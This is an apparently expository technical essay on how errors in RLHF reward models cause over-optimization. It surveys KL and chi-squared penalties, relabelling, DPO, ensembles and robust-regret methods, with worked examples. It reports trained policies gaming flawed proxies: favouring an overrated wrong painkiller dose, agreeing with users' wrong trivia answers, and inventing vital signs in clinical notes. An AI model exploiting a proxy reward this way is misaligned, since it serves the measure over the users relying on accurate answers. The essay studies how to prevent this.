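**Fresh comparisons** can reveal the error in the painkiller example if the labellers know the right dose. At η = 4, the policy gives the wrong dose 74 percent of the time, so they would notice the problem in the first few answers. Labellers who don't know the dose and prefer confident formatting will approve the same answers that r̂ scores highly.

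Comparisons between policies still count preferences without measuring their strength. Suppose that in the 70/30 example the old policy gives A and B equally often and the new one always gives A. If users compare one output from each and choose at random when the two are identical, the new policy wins 51.3 percent of the time, even though the average value falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

A/B tests compare models using real users and their own prompts instead of labellers and test prompts. Because each user is randomly assigned a model, any difference in a recorded measure is due to the models or to chance. The developer can estimate that difference without assuming a Bradley–Terry model, but still has to decide what to record. A user who returns more often may be getting better help, or may be growing dependent on a flattering model. Ratings may also mislead, since the users who give them may not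 be typical.

**Delayed outcomes** come closest to what people usually want from advice. For example, users in both groups could report how they are sleeping two weeks after asking how to sleep better. These measures need large samples because a single answer has little effect on most outcomes. A developer would need about 6,300 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, and about 39,000 in each group for a difference of 0.02. If one model causes more users to stop responding, the missing reports can bias the result.

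Some valuable answers also have no obvious later outcome. A user may enjoy a poem, or prefer an honest explanation even though it doesn't change what they do. For such answers, immediate judgments may be the better evidence. If immediate ratings improve while later outcomes get worse, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each.

All these tests compare existing policies. They can show that a new model serves users worse than the old one, but they can't measure its full regret, which is defined relative to the best possible policy, π*, which nobody has built. If every candidate was trained on the same faulty reward, the winner of every test may still be far from π*.

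## Do policy limits, new labels or direct preference training help?

A developer who suspects that r̂ is wrong can restrict the policy, collect labels where errors would do the most harm, or change how comparisons are used to train the policy. Which of these helps depends on the source of the error. It may come from too few comparisons, or from poor coverage, meaning that labellers rarely saw the responses that the optimized policy gives. It may also come from the rest of the difference between r∞ and r*, which is due to unrepresentative labellers, the way the fit combines disagreements, or too simple a reward model.

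### What a KL penalty buys and forgoes

A KL penalty limits how much probability the policy can move onto responses that r̂ overrates, whatever the cause of the error, but it doesn't correct r̂. In the painkiller example, where r̂ overrates the wrong dose, even the best optimization strength, η ≈ 0.82, raised the average population reward only from 0.34 to 0.42.

The same penalty also limits improvement where r̂ is correct. If r̂ had equalled r*, the average would have been 0.58 at η = 0.82 and 0.97 at η = 4. The developer has to choose η without knowing whether r̂ is accurate, although the number of comparisons is a rough guide to how much drift to allow.

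In the 70/30 example, the fitted reward ranks the worse answer first, so optimization lowers the average value from the start, and a stronger penalty only makes that drop smaller.

The KL penalty fails with heavy-tailed errors, and it also penalizes rare responses too weakly, because it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. The penalty for always giving a one-in-a-million response is 3.5 times the penalty for always giving a one-in-fifty response, but labellers would have seen the rarer response 20,000 times less often.

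### A penalty that matches coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. It depends on the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π0(y|x)],

which equals 1 if π is the reference policy. For a policy that always gives one response, C is 1 divided by that response's probability under π0, so it is 50 for the one-in-fifty response and a million for the one-in-a-million response.

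Their guarantee assumes that all labellers share one reward, that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policy class contains the best penalized policy. Under these assumptions, r∞ equals r* up to a constant for each prompt, so the result concerns only estimation and coverage.

The main idea of the proof is short. For each prompt, shift r̂ so that its average under π0 matches that of r*, and let ε be the root-mean-square error that remains on responses from π0. This error shrinks like 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. For any other policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

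E_π|r̂ − r*| = E_π0[(π/π0)·|r̂ − r*|] ≤ ε·√C(π),

because the average of (π/π0)² under π0 is C(π). Now let π̂ maximize E_π[r̂] − λ·C(π), where λ is the price of poor coverage, and let π* be any policy to compare it with. The earlier regret bound, which adds the errors of r̂ on the two policies, becomes

regret ≤ ε·√C(π*) + ε·√C(π̂) + λ·C(π*) − λ·C(π̂).

The two terms that contain π̂ add up to at most ε²/(4λ), however badly the comparisons cover π̂. Setting λ = ε/(2√C(π*)) then limits the regret to 2ε·√C(π*). If π0 covers some good policy well, the developer will get a policy nearly as good, even if r̂ is badly wrong about responses that nobody compared. A KL penalty can't cancel the error in this way, because the penalty may grow only like the logarithm of C(π̂).

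Huang and colleagues compare the KL and chi-squared penalties using an example in which π0 gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each appear with probability 1/(2n). A set of n comparisons has a fair chance of including neither, and the fitted reward may then rank the worthless answer first. With a weak KL penalty, the policy moves to that answer. With a strong one, it stays too close to π0 to match the safe answer. The chi-squared penalty reduces regret relative to the safe answer to about 1/√n.

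Their algorithm gives both penalties the same weight, 1/η, for practical reasons. With the same faulty r̂, it affects the painkiller answers as follows.

| η | Wrong doses, KL only | Average population reward, KL only | Wrong doses, both penalties | Average population reward, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.41 | 4% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 74% | −1.22 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 100% | −2.00 | 21% | 0.37 |

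At the best strength for each method, users get 0.57 with the KL and chi-squared penalties together and 0.42 with KL alone. Under the KL penalty alone, a response's probability can grow exponentially with η, but adding the chi-squared penalty keeps the growth roughly linear. The slower growth protects users because the overrated answer is rare under π0. In the 70/30 example, both answers are common, so the penalty can't separate the wrong one from the right one.

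The guarantee also has a constant that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best λ depends on C(π*), which the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have such a guarantee for general preferences, which may form cycles and need not come from one reward. They construct two problems in which π0 covers the best policy well, where "best" means that no other policy beats it on average. Any algorithm falls short by a fixed amount on at least one of them, however many comparisons it has.

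### When the reward model is too simple

Huang and colleagues assume that the model can fit the truth. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop that assumption. Let ζ be the smallest possible worst-case error of a reward model in the developer's class, over all prompts and responses. In each of T rounds, their algorithm answers a prompt, receives a noisy measurement of the answer's true reward and refits. Up to a constant, its total regret under the KL-penalized objective is at most

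η·(d·log(N·T/δ) + T·ζ²),

where N is the number of reward functions in the class, d measures how hard the class is to explore, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. Dividing by T gives the average regret per round. The part that depends on d then shrinks towards zero if d grows slowly, but ηζ² stays the same however many rounds there are.

The form of this term follows from a short calculation. Under the KL-penalized objective, tilting π0 by a reward r instead of r* gives regret of at most η/2 times the variance of r* − r, taken under the policy tilted by whichever mixture of the two rewards makes that variance largest. If r is always within ζ of r*, the variance is at most ζ² and the regret at most ηζ²/2. For rewards between 0 and 1, with ζ = 0.1 and η = 4, this bound is 0.02. A stronger KL penalty lowers the bound proportionally, but it also lowers the benchmark, because regret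 is measured against the best policy under the same penalty.

The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the loss persists in any particular case. A single string makes ζ large if every available reward model is far off on it, even if no policy would ever produce that string. ζ also covers only the limits of the reward model, because Hong and colleagues assume that feedback measures the true reward apart from random noise. The bound therefore leaves out unrepresentative labellers and the information lost in comparisons.

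Their algorithm treats uncertainty in the opposite way to the chi-squared penalty. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose estimates are uncertain, so that the model tries them and gets feedback on them. This makes sense only if feedback continues during training. A developer with a fixed dataset has to avoid such responses.

### Relabelling and reweighting

The most direct way to repair coverage is to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, refit r̂ and continue training. In the painkiller example, the wrong dose appears in about 4 percent of pairs drawn from π0 and about 16 percent after tilting with η = 1. If the labellers know the correct dose, the wrong dose's score will soon fall. Each round is expensive because it needs new labels and another training run.

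*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a way to get part of this benefit from the comparisons a developer already has. When a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, its best fit depends on which pairs it is trained on. The best fit on π0's responses therefore generally differs from the best fit on the current policy's responses, even with unlimited comparisons.

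Suppose a reward model for the painkiller answers has only one feature, how confident an answer sounds, which is 0 for the vague answer, 1 for the correct one and 2 for the wrong dose. All labellers share r* and choose by the Bradley–Terry model. With unlimited pairs from π0, the fitted scores are 0, 0.59 and 1.18, because most informative pairs contain a vague answer and a correct one. After tilting by these scores with η = 4, 33 percent of answers give the wrong dose and the average population reward falls to −0.07.

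The correction multiplies each old comparison's contribution to the fit by

[π(y1|x)·π(y2|x)] / [π0(y1|x)·π0(y2|x)],

where π is the current policy. This is importance weighting. A pair with a correct answer and a wrong dose now counts 25 times as much as before, and a pair with a vague answer and a correct one counts 0.22 times as much. The refitted scores are 0, −1.36 and −2.71, so the wrong dose drops to last place. A further step with η = 1, starting from the current policy, reduces wrong doses to 8 percent and raises the average to 0.41. But the refitted model now ranks the vague answer above the correct one, and a step with η = 4 would make nearly every answer vague. Reweighting chooses where a model that is too simple will be accurate, so the policy has to stay near that region.

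Ackermann and colleagues therefore alternate between refitting the reward and training the policy, and after each refit they measure drift from the latest policy instead of from π0. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model both to label the pairs and to judge the results. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time. The new method reached 71.4 percent with two rounds and 73.6 percent with three, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano labeled the pairs and judged the results instead, the rate was 57.0 percent with ordinary PPO, 62.9 percent with two rounds of the new method and 70.4 percent with three.

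It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the weights. For long texts, the ratios vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. In a single-run comparison, PPO won 59.6 percent of the time. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the policy from which drift is measured raised this to 67.5 percent. The full method reached 68.6 percent with two rounds and 71.7 percent with three. Weakening PPO's usual KL penalty didn't match the full method, so the moving reference policy seems to matter in itself.

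Without flattening, a few comparisons with large weights can dominate the fit, and the paper's bound on the error from a finite dataset grows in proportion to the largest weight. Weighting cannot help with a response that nobody compared. It also requires the developer to know how probable each compared response was under the model that wrote it, which may be impossible for data collected from other models.

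### Choosing what experts should label

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a developer who has an inexpensive judge and can afford a few expert labels before training. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge, then optimizes against the corrected score r. Their bound resembles the calculation above:

regret ≤ (η/2)·(coverage factor)·(variance of r* − r on the labelled distribution).

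Here r* is the experts' verdict. An optimized policy gives each response with some probability, and the developer sends that response to an expert with some probability. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of the first probability to the second, over all responses and all policies tilted by a mixture of r and r*.

Since the developer doesn't know r*, the method considers a set of plausible rewards. For each response, it takes the highest probability that the tilted policy for any of these rewards would give it. Dividing these maxima by their sum, Z, gives the envelope, from which the developer draws responses to label. The envelope's worst ratio is exactly Z. No distribution can have a lower worst ratio, because its probabilities would add up to more than one.

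For the painkiller question, suppose the developer is sure of the values of the vague and correct answers but thinks the wrong dose could be worth anything from −2 to 2. At η = 4, the highest probabilities across that range are 0.03 for the vague answer, 0.97 for the correct one and 0.74 for the wrong dose. Under the envelope, 42 percent of the labels then go to the wrong dose, compared with 2 percent under π0.

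Real models have too many possible responses for such a list. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that r* and the corrected score both lie within a certain distance of the judge's score. The envelope then depends only on how probable each response is under the policy optimized against the original judge, so a developer can draw responses from that policy and keep the less probable ones more often. Labelling the policy's outputs without this adjustment works less well when the judge overrates several kinds of bad answer by different amounts, presumably because the outputs then include few examples of the less overrated kinds.

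In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another model rewrote the judge's scoring rules using eight labelled notes, drawn either from the original model or from the envelope.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality by the reference rating |
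|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope labels prevented most of the harm, but quality hardly rose above its starting level. The experiment used GPT-5.6 Terra instead of physicians as the reference, so it doesn't show that physicians would prefer the notes.

A second experiment isolates the effect of choosing which answers to label. A model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. It was wrong 3.1 percent of the time. Optimizing it against a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7 percent. The researchers then replaced the judge's score with the correct one for every labelled answer. The error rate was still above 33 percent after 256 labels on answers drawn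 from the original model, but it was 2.1 percent after 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope. Collecting all 116 possible labels took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

Relabelling, reweighting and envelope sampling all improve coverage, but they don't change who the annotators are or how their judgments are combined. In the 70/30 example, A still beats B whichever policy generated the answers and however the developer weights the pairs. If the annotators are experts who want different things from a clinical note than users do, better sampling will help the developer learn the experts' preference more efficiently, but not the users'.

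### The reward inside direct preference optimization

Because direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, it might seem to remove the faulty proxy. But the formula for the tilted policy can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(x,y) = (1/η)·log(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) + (1/η)·log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) cancels in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ((1/η)·[log(π(y1|x)/π0(y1|x)) − log(π(y2|x)/π0(y2|x))]).

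DPO adjusts π to maximise the probability of the recorded choices under this formula. The formula gives every policy an implicit reward, and the trained policy is exactly the tilted policy for its own implicit reward. DPO does not change the labellers, the pairs or the rule for combining disagreements.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example of how little the comparisons may determine the policy. There are three responses, and the data contain two comparisons, both between the first and second responses, with each winning once. If π0 gives these two responses equally often, any π that also does so minimizes the DPO loss. A policy that gives each of them half the time therefore fits the data no better than one that gives each 0.1 percent of the time and the third response, which nobody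 has judged, 99.8 percent of the time.

The experiments used models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared their summaries with existing ones. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, much as the gold score had in the 2022 reward-model experiments. With weak penalties, most models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The win rate fell less for larger models, and the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons didn't predict the win rate. These models are small by current standards, but the derivation holds at any size.

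The chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues replaces log z in DPO with z + log z, where z = π/π0, and caps extreme reward differences. The researchers compared the two methods on the same summarization task, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The weight of the penalty on drift is β, which equals 1/η.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, chi-squared method | Win rate, DPO |
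|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At their best settings, the methods perform too similarly to tell which is better. The new penalty mainly helps when a developer trains too long or sets β too low. Even with the penalty, the win rate falls after four passes at the higher β.

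Gopalan and co-authors argue that DPO can add its own misspecification, because it estimates the reward using only the implicit rewards of the available policies. In the one-feature example, suppose the policy can change only by multiplying π0 by exp(θ·c), where c is how confident an answer sounds and θ is adjustable. Its implicit reward must then be proportional to c. With unlimited comparisons from π0 and η = 4, DPO gives scores of 0, 0.59 and 1.18 and an average population reward of −0.07, below the reference policy's 0.34.

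A separate reward model without this restriction would assign the wrong dose a reward of −2. Optimizing the same restricted policy against that reward, with the same KL penalty, gives an average of 0.41. Both methods use the same comparisons and the same set of policies, but DPO selects the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, while the two-stage method selects the one with the highest expected reward. Real language models are far more flexible than a policy with one adjustable number, so the difference may be much smaller in practice. A separate reward model also loses its advantage if it is just as restricted.

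The experiments by Ackermann and colleagues don't show a consistent winner either. On summaries with the 1-billion-parameter policy, DPO won 43.7 percent of the time and PPO 62.9 percent. On chatbot prompts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO won slightly more often, 67.6 percent of the time against 66.1 percent for PPO. DPO also tended to do better when there were few comparisons.

### Doubly robust estimators

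Doubly robust estimators combine a model of people's preferences with weights based on the reference policy, and they remain correct in large samples if either is right. Suppose the developer wants to know how often an answer from a new policy π would beat one from π0. The data are pairs (y1, y2) drawn from π0, with L = 1 if the labeller chose y1 and L = 0 otherwise. Let ĝ(y1,y2) be a model's prediction of the chance that y1 wins. The estimate is

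average of ĝ(y,y2), with y drawn from π, + average of [π(y1)/π0(y1)]·(L − ĝ(y1,y2)).

If ĝ is right, the prediction errors L − ĝ average zero for every pair, so mistakes in the weights don't bias the estimate. If the probabilities under π0 are right, the weights make the second average cancel the error in the first.

If a policy always gives the wrong painkiller dose, a developer using r̂ to predict preferences would expect it to beat π0's answers 82 percent of the time. The true figure is 10 percent if labellers share r* and follow the Bradley–Terry model. The wrong dose is y1 in 2 percent of pairs, and each of these pairs gets a weight of 50. The correction averages −72 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 10 percent. If the developer mistakenly believed that π0 gives the wrong dose 4 percent of the time, the weight would be 25 and the correction would only bring the estimate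 down to 46 percent, because both r̂ and the assumed frequency would be wrong.

The estimator still needs coverage. Of 1,000 comparisons, about 20 have the wrong dose as y1, and the standard error is about 17 percentage points. If nobody compared a response, its estimate relies entirely on ĝ.

A doubly robust estimator can use any model of preferences as ĝ, so a mistaken Bradley–Terry assumption need not bias the estimated win rate. But the win rate measures how often labellers prefer a policy's responses, not how much users value them on average. In the 70/30 example, the estimator would correctly find that always giving A wins more often than always giving B, so a developer who maximized the win rate would still choose A.

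## What is gained by planning for errors in the reward?

A developer who can't find every error in r̂ can still allow for errors when choosing the policy. To see where they might be, the developer can train an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons but started from different random weights. The models tend to give similar scores to responses like those that labellers compared, and different scores to unfamiliar ones.

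The developer must then combine several scores into one. The usual choices are the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple λ of the variance. Suppose five members all score the vague painkiller answer 0 and the correct one 1, but give the confident answer with the wrong dose 3, 3, 2.5, 2.5 and −1. The wrong dose averages 2, so optimizing the average still favors it. Its minimum is −1, and its score with the variance penalty at λ = 0.5 is about 0.56, so the correct answer, at 1, scores highest under either rule.

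Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues recount the early experiments in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026). Coste and colleagues introduced these rules to RLHF in 2023 and found that the pessimistic ones reduced over-optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but noted that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same way. They also found that taking the minimum can do worse than taking the average when an ensemble is too small or its members are too alike.

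Running several reward models takes a lot of memory and computation. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared three separate 1.3-billion-parameter reward models with one network that had three output layers, using the minimum score in both cases. They evaluated the results with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With ordinary PPO and one reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, the familiar pattern of overoptimisation. The three output layers limited the fall about as well as the three separate models, with less memory and training. But output layers on one network share almost all their learned parameters, and Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier finding that disagreement among such layers was only weakly related to the model's actual errors.

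### Errors that every member shares

Suppose that each member's error on a response has variance σ², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of an average over n members then has variance

σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five ensemble members cuts the variance of the error by 40 percent, and no number of members can cut it by more than half. The variance the developer observes between members averages only σ²·(1 − ρ), which excludes the error they all share. Neither taking the minimum reward across members nor penalizing their variance can correct that shared error.

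Monteiro Paes and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that the members are independent draws with bounded rewards and that their errors average zero on every response. They prove that the policy optimized against the average of n members then approaches the quality of the policy optimized against r*, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. They leave systematic bias to future work.

Members trained on the same comparisons rarely meet this assumption. If no labeller saw a confident answer with the wrong dose, all five members may have learned to score neatly formatted answers higher. In the 70/30 example, where most users mildly prefer A and a minority strongly prefers B, every member with enough data will score A 0.10 above B, so the whole ensemble will agree on the wrong ranking.

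### One score from a distribution of rewards

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from a single formula. They replace the single score for a response with a probability distribution p over its possible rewards, which could come from an ensemble or from one reward model that outputs a mean and a variance. Then they imagine an opponent who can replace p with a less favorable distribution q, but pays for the change in KL divergence. The developer uses the score

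minimum over q of E_q[r] + (1/c)·KL(q‖p),

where c sets how cheaply the opponent can change the distribution. The calculation that gave the tilted policy also solves this problem, with the sign reversed. The opponent's best choice is proportional to p·exp(−c·r), and the resulting score is

−(1/c)·log E_p[exp(−c·r)].

As c goes to zero, this expression becomes the average. As c grows, it approaches the lowest reward that p allows, which for an ensemble is the minimum over its members. If p is normal, the expression equals the mean minus c/2 times the variance, which is exactly the variance penalty with λ = c/2.

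For the five scores of the wrong-dose answer, the exact formula and the variance penalty give:

| c | Exact score | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 4 | −0.60 | −3.75 |

At c = 4, the penalty puts the score far below −1, the lowest that any member gave. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify a score that low. They still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of p is hard to estimate from a few members. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71 percent with five members and normally distributed scores.

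The value of c must also be chosen, and Hahami and colleagues set it equal to the optimization strength η for simplicity, though they acknowledge that the two control different things. Pessimism needs a reason beyond uncertainty, such as distrust of p or a special concern about bad outcomes. Someone who believed p and wanted the highest expected reward would use the mean. The paper also derives a Bayesian rule that raises the scores of uncertain responses, and at c = 1 this rule would give the wrong-dose answer a score of 2.56.

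All these rules also need a distribution whose spread matches the reward model's errors. Hahami and colleagues note that standard training gives a 51 percent preference and a 99 percent preference the same label, which makes the model's confidence less reliable. They suggest recording a confidence level with each judgment.

### Worst value and worst regret

The developer can also specify a set of plausible rewards around r̂, called an ambiguity set, without assigning them probabilities, and look for a policy that does well under every reward in the set. In the standard version, distributionally robust optimization, the developer chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over the set. Wang and colleagues propose minimizing the worst-case regret instead, where regret is how far the policy's value falls below that of the best policy for the same reward. A reward under which every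 policy does badly then has little influence on the choice.

Their set starts from probability distributions over reward functions. It contains those within a Wasserstein distance δ of r̂, which measures how far the rewards have to move on average to turn one distribution into another. Because one policy serves everyone, only the average reward of each distribution matters. For a prompt with n possible responses, the set therefore reduces to all rewards s with

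|s_1 − r̂_1| + … + |s_n − r̂_n| ≤ δ.

The left side is the ℓ1 distance between s and r̂, and δ is a total budget for errors on the prompt. Let π_i be the probability of response i. An opponent who wants to reduce the policy's value gains π_i for each unit by which he lowers the reward of response i. He therefore spends the whole budget on the most common response, and the worst value is

Σ_i π_i·r̂_i − δ·max_i π_i.

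For regret, suppose that response i turns out to be the best one under s. The regret is then s_i minus the policy's average reward. Raising s_i by one unit increases the regret by 1 − π_i, because the policy also benefits on the occasions when it gives that response. Lowering some other response j by one unit increases the regret by π_j, which can't exceed 1 − π_i. The opponent can therefore do no better than spend the whole budget on raising response i. Choosing the worst i gives

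worst regret = δ + max_i(r̂_i − δ·π_i) − Σ_j π_j·r̂_j.

The response that attains the maximum has a high score but too little probability, given that score.

Let t be the maximum. For a given t, the best policy gives each response scoring above t a probability of at least (r̂_i − t)/δ and gives those below t none. Any leftover probability goes to the response with the highest score. Lowering t slightly reduces the worst regret directly by the same amount, but it also moves probability from the top response to every other response above t. For each unit that t falls, this shift adds regret equal to the sum of those responses' gaps from the top score, divided by δ. The developer lowers t until the probability runs out or the added regret per unit exceeds 1. Wang and colleagues call the result a water-filling rule, with t as the water level.

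Suppose r̂ = (1.0, 0.8, 0.2) and δ = 0.5. Lowering t from 1.0 to 0.8 uses 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 of the probability, which is below 1, so the second response also receives some. With only the top two responses above t, the probabilities sum to 1 when (1.0 − t) + (0.8 − t) = 0.5, which gives t = 0.65. Their probabilities are 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 and 0.15/0.5 = 0.3.

| Policy | Probabilities | Worst value | Worst regret |
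|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Robust value | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Robust regret | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.59 | 0.21 |

If the scores of the top two responses changed places, the robust-value policy would still split its probability evenly between them, while the robust-regret policy would become (0.3, 0.7, 0). The robust-value rule penalizes only the largest probability, whichever response has it. It uses the scores to decide how many responses to include, then treats those responses alike. The robust-regret policy keeps the order at every budget:

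| δ | Robust value | Robust regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 0.25 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| 2 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |

This contrast depends on the shape of the set. Suppose each score could be wrong by up to 0.25 separately, without a shared budget. An opponent would then lower every reward by 0.25, which reduces the value of every policy equally, so the robust-value policy would be greedy. The robust-regret policy would still be (0.7, 0.3, 0), because Wang and colleagues show that separate limits of δ have the same effect on it as a shared budget of 2δ. The robust-value rule is thus too cautious under a shared budget and not cautious at all under separate limits.

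Wang and colleagues also prove that if r* ranks the responses in the same order as r̂, the robust-regret policy has at least as high a true value as the robust-value policy under the shared budget. If r* equals r̂ in the example, their true values are 0.94 and 0.90, but the greedy policy gets 1.0. Neither precaution is necessary under the theorem's condition if a policy can put all its probability on one response, because r̂ already ranks the best response first.

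### Turning the rule into a training reward

No developer can list every response, so Wang and colleagues turn the rule into a change in the training reward. Minimizing the worst regret is the same as maximizing

Σ_i π_i·r̂_i − max_i(r̂_i − δ·π_i).

The derivative of the objective with respect to π_i is r̂_i, plus δ if response i has the largest value of r̂_i − δ·π_i. The developer can therefore train as usual after adding a bonus of δ to that response's score. As the response becomes more common, its value of r̂_i − δ·π_i falls, and the bonus moves to another response.

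The developer samples only a few responses, and the one that attains the maximum will probably not be among them. Wang and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a smooth version that spreads the bonus over responses in proportion to exp((r̂_i − δ·π_i)/τ). A low temperature τ keeps the result close to the exact rule but makes it harder to estimate from samples. They add this to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The extra computation is negligible, because the model already computes each answer's probability while generating it.

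The error budget can grow during training. In the method's general form, the budget for a prompt is

δ_0 + α·KL(π‖π0),

where δ_0 and α are constants that the developer chooses. The reason is the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which allows a larger average error as the policy drifts. The bound's other term depends on r*, and Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant. They use the KL divergence only to set the budget and don't penalize drift.

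The bonus can initially favor the wrong response. For the painkiller answers with δ = 4, which equals the size of the error in r̂, the values of r̂_i − δ·π_i under π0 are −2.4 for the vague answer, −0.52 for the correct one and 1.92 for the wrong dose. The wrong dose gets the bonus because it has a high score and is rare. The exact robust-regret policy gives it 58 percent of the time, for an average population reward of −0.83. This is better than the greedy policy's −2 but well below the reference policy's 0.34. The chi-squared penalty has the opposite effect because it penalizes rare responses more heavily.

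### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The gold model was a reward model built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a text-classification network. It labelled 20,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these to fine-tune a smaller proxy with about 184 million parameters. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 85.7 percent of 5,000 held-out pairs. Each run had 300 updates, with 16 answers per prompt and no KL penalty.

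The comparison included two ensembles, a method that discourages responses unlike those in the preference data (BSPO), and one that adds a penalty from an auxiliary reward model (InfoRM). The results below are averages over five runs. They show each method's highest gold score, measured as improvement over the starting policy, along with the proxy score and KL divergence at that point.

| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score at peak | KL at peak |
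|---|---|---|---|
| Robust regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Robust regret, bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| Robust value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

The best robust-regret method beat GRPO by 0.16 and robust value by 0.64. The simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer, also did much better than robust value, but slightly worse than PPO and GRPO. Planning for regret improved on ordinary training only when combined with the smooth bonus and the growing budget.

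The ensembles' poor results are hard to interpret because their five members were small networks of several kinds, while the other methods used the fine-tuned DeBERTa proxy. In further runs with a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 percent of pairs, the methods performed much more alike. With an untuned proxy that agreed on 73.6 percent, over-optimization was worse and the methods' gold scores differed more.

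The published formula for the smooth bonus leaves some doubt about how the improvement came about. Let p_k be answer k's share of the total probability of the G sampled answers, and let a_k = r̂_k − δ·p_k, with δ now scaled to the size of the group. The bonus for answer k is

δ·G·exp(a_k/τ) / Σ_l [exp(a_l/τ)/p_l].

If all the answers are equally probable, the formula divides δ among them as intended. But one very improbable answer makes the denominator huge and shrinks every bonus. Two answers of 128 tokens (the maximum length here) differ in probability by a factor of a million if the tokens of one are on average 11 percent more probable. With G = 16, δ = 40 and similar values of a_k, no bonus in a group with two such answers would exceed about 0.0006. The code may treat probabilities differently, but the formula as written would often make the method almost identical to GRPO.

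### Does the set contain the true reward?

Robust planning gives a guarantee only if r* lies in the ambiguity set, so the developer has to know roughly how wrong r̂ is. Wang and colleagues set the initial budget by scoring a pilot sample with both the proxy and the gold model. They also used the gold model to tune α, τ and other settings and to evaluate the result, though never as the training reward during policy optimization. A developer has no access to r* for tuning or evaluation. Human ratings of a pilot sample could replace the gold model, but only for responses that π0 already gives and only if the raters represent the users.

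Adding up errors over all possible responses causes another problem. Suppose a prompt has n possible texts, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 5, and r̂ is wrong by 0.1 on average. The budget that just covers this error is 0.1·n, and the exact robust-regret policy then spreads its probability over the top fifth of all possible texts, which would serve a language model's users badly. Wang and colleagues avoid this by scaling the budget down to the sampled group, on the rough assumption that every text is about equally probable. This makes the method usable, but the exact guarantee no longer applies.

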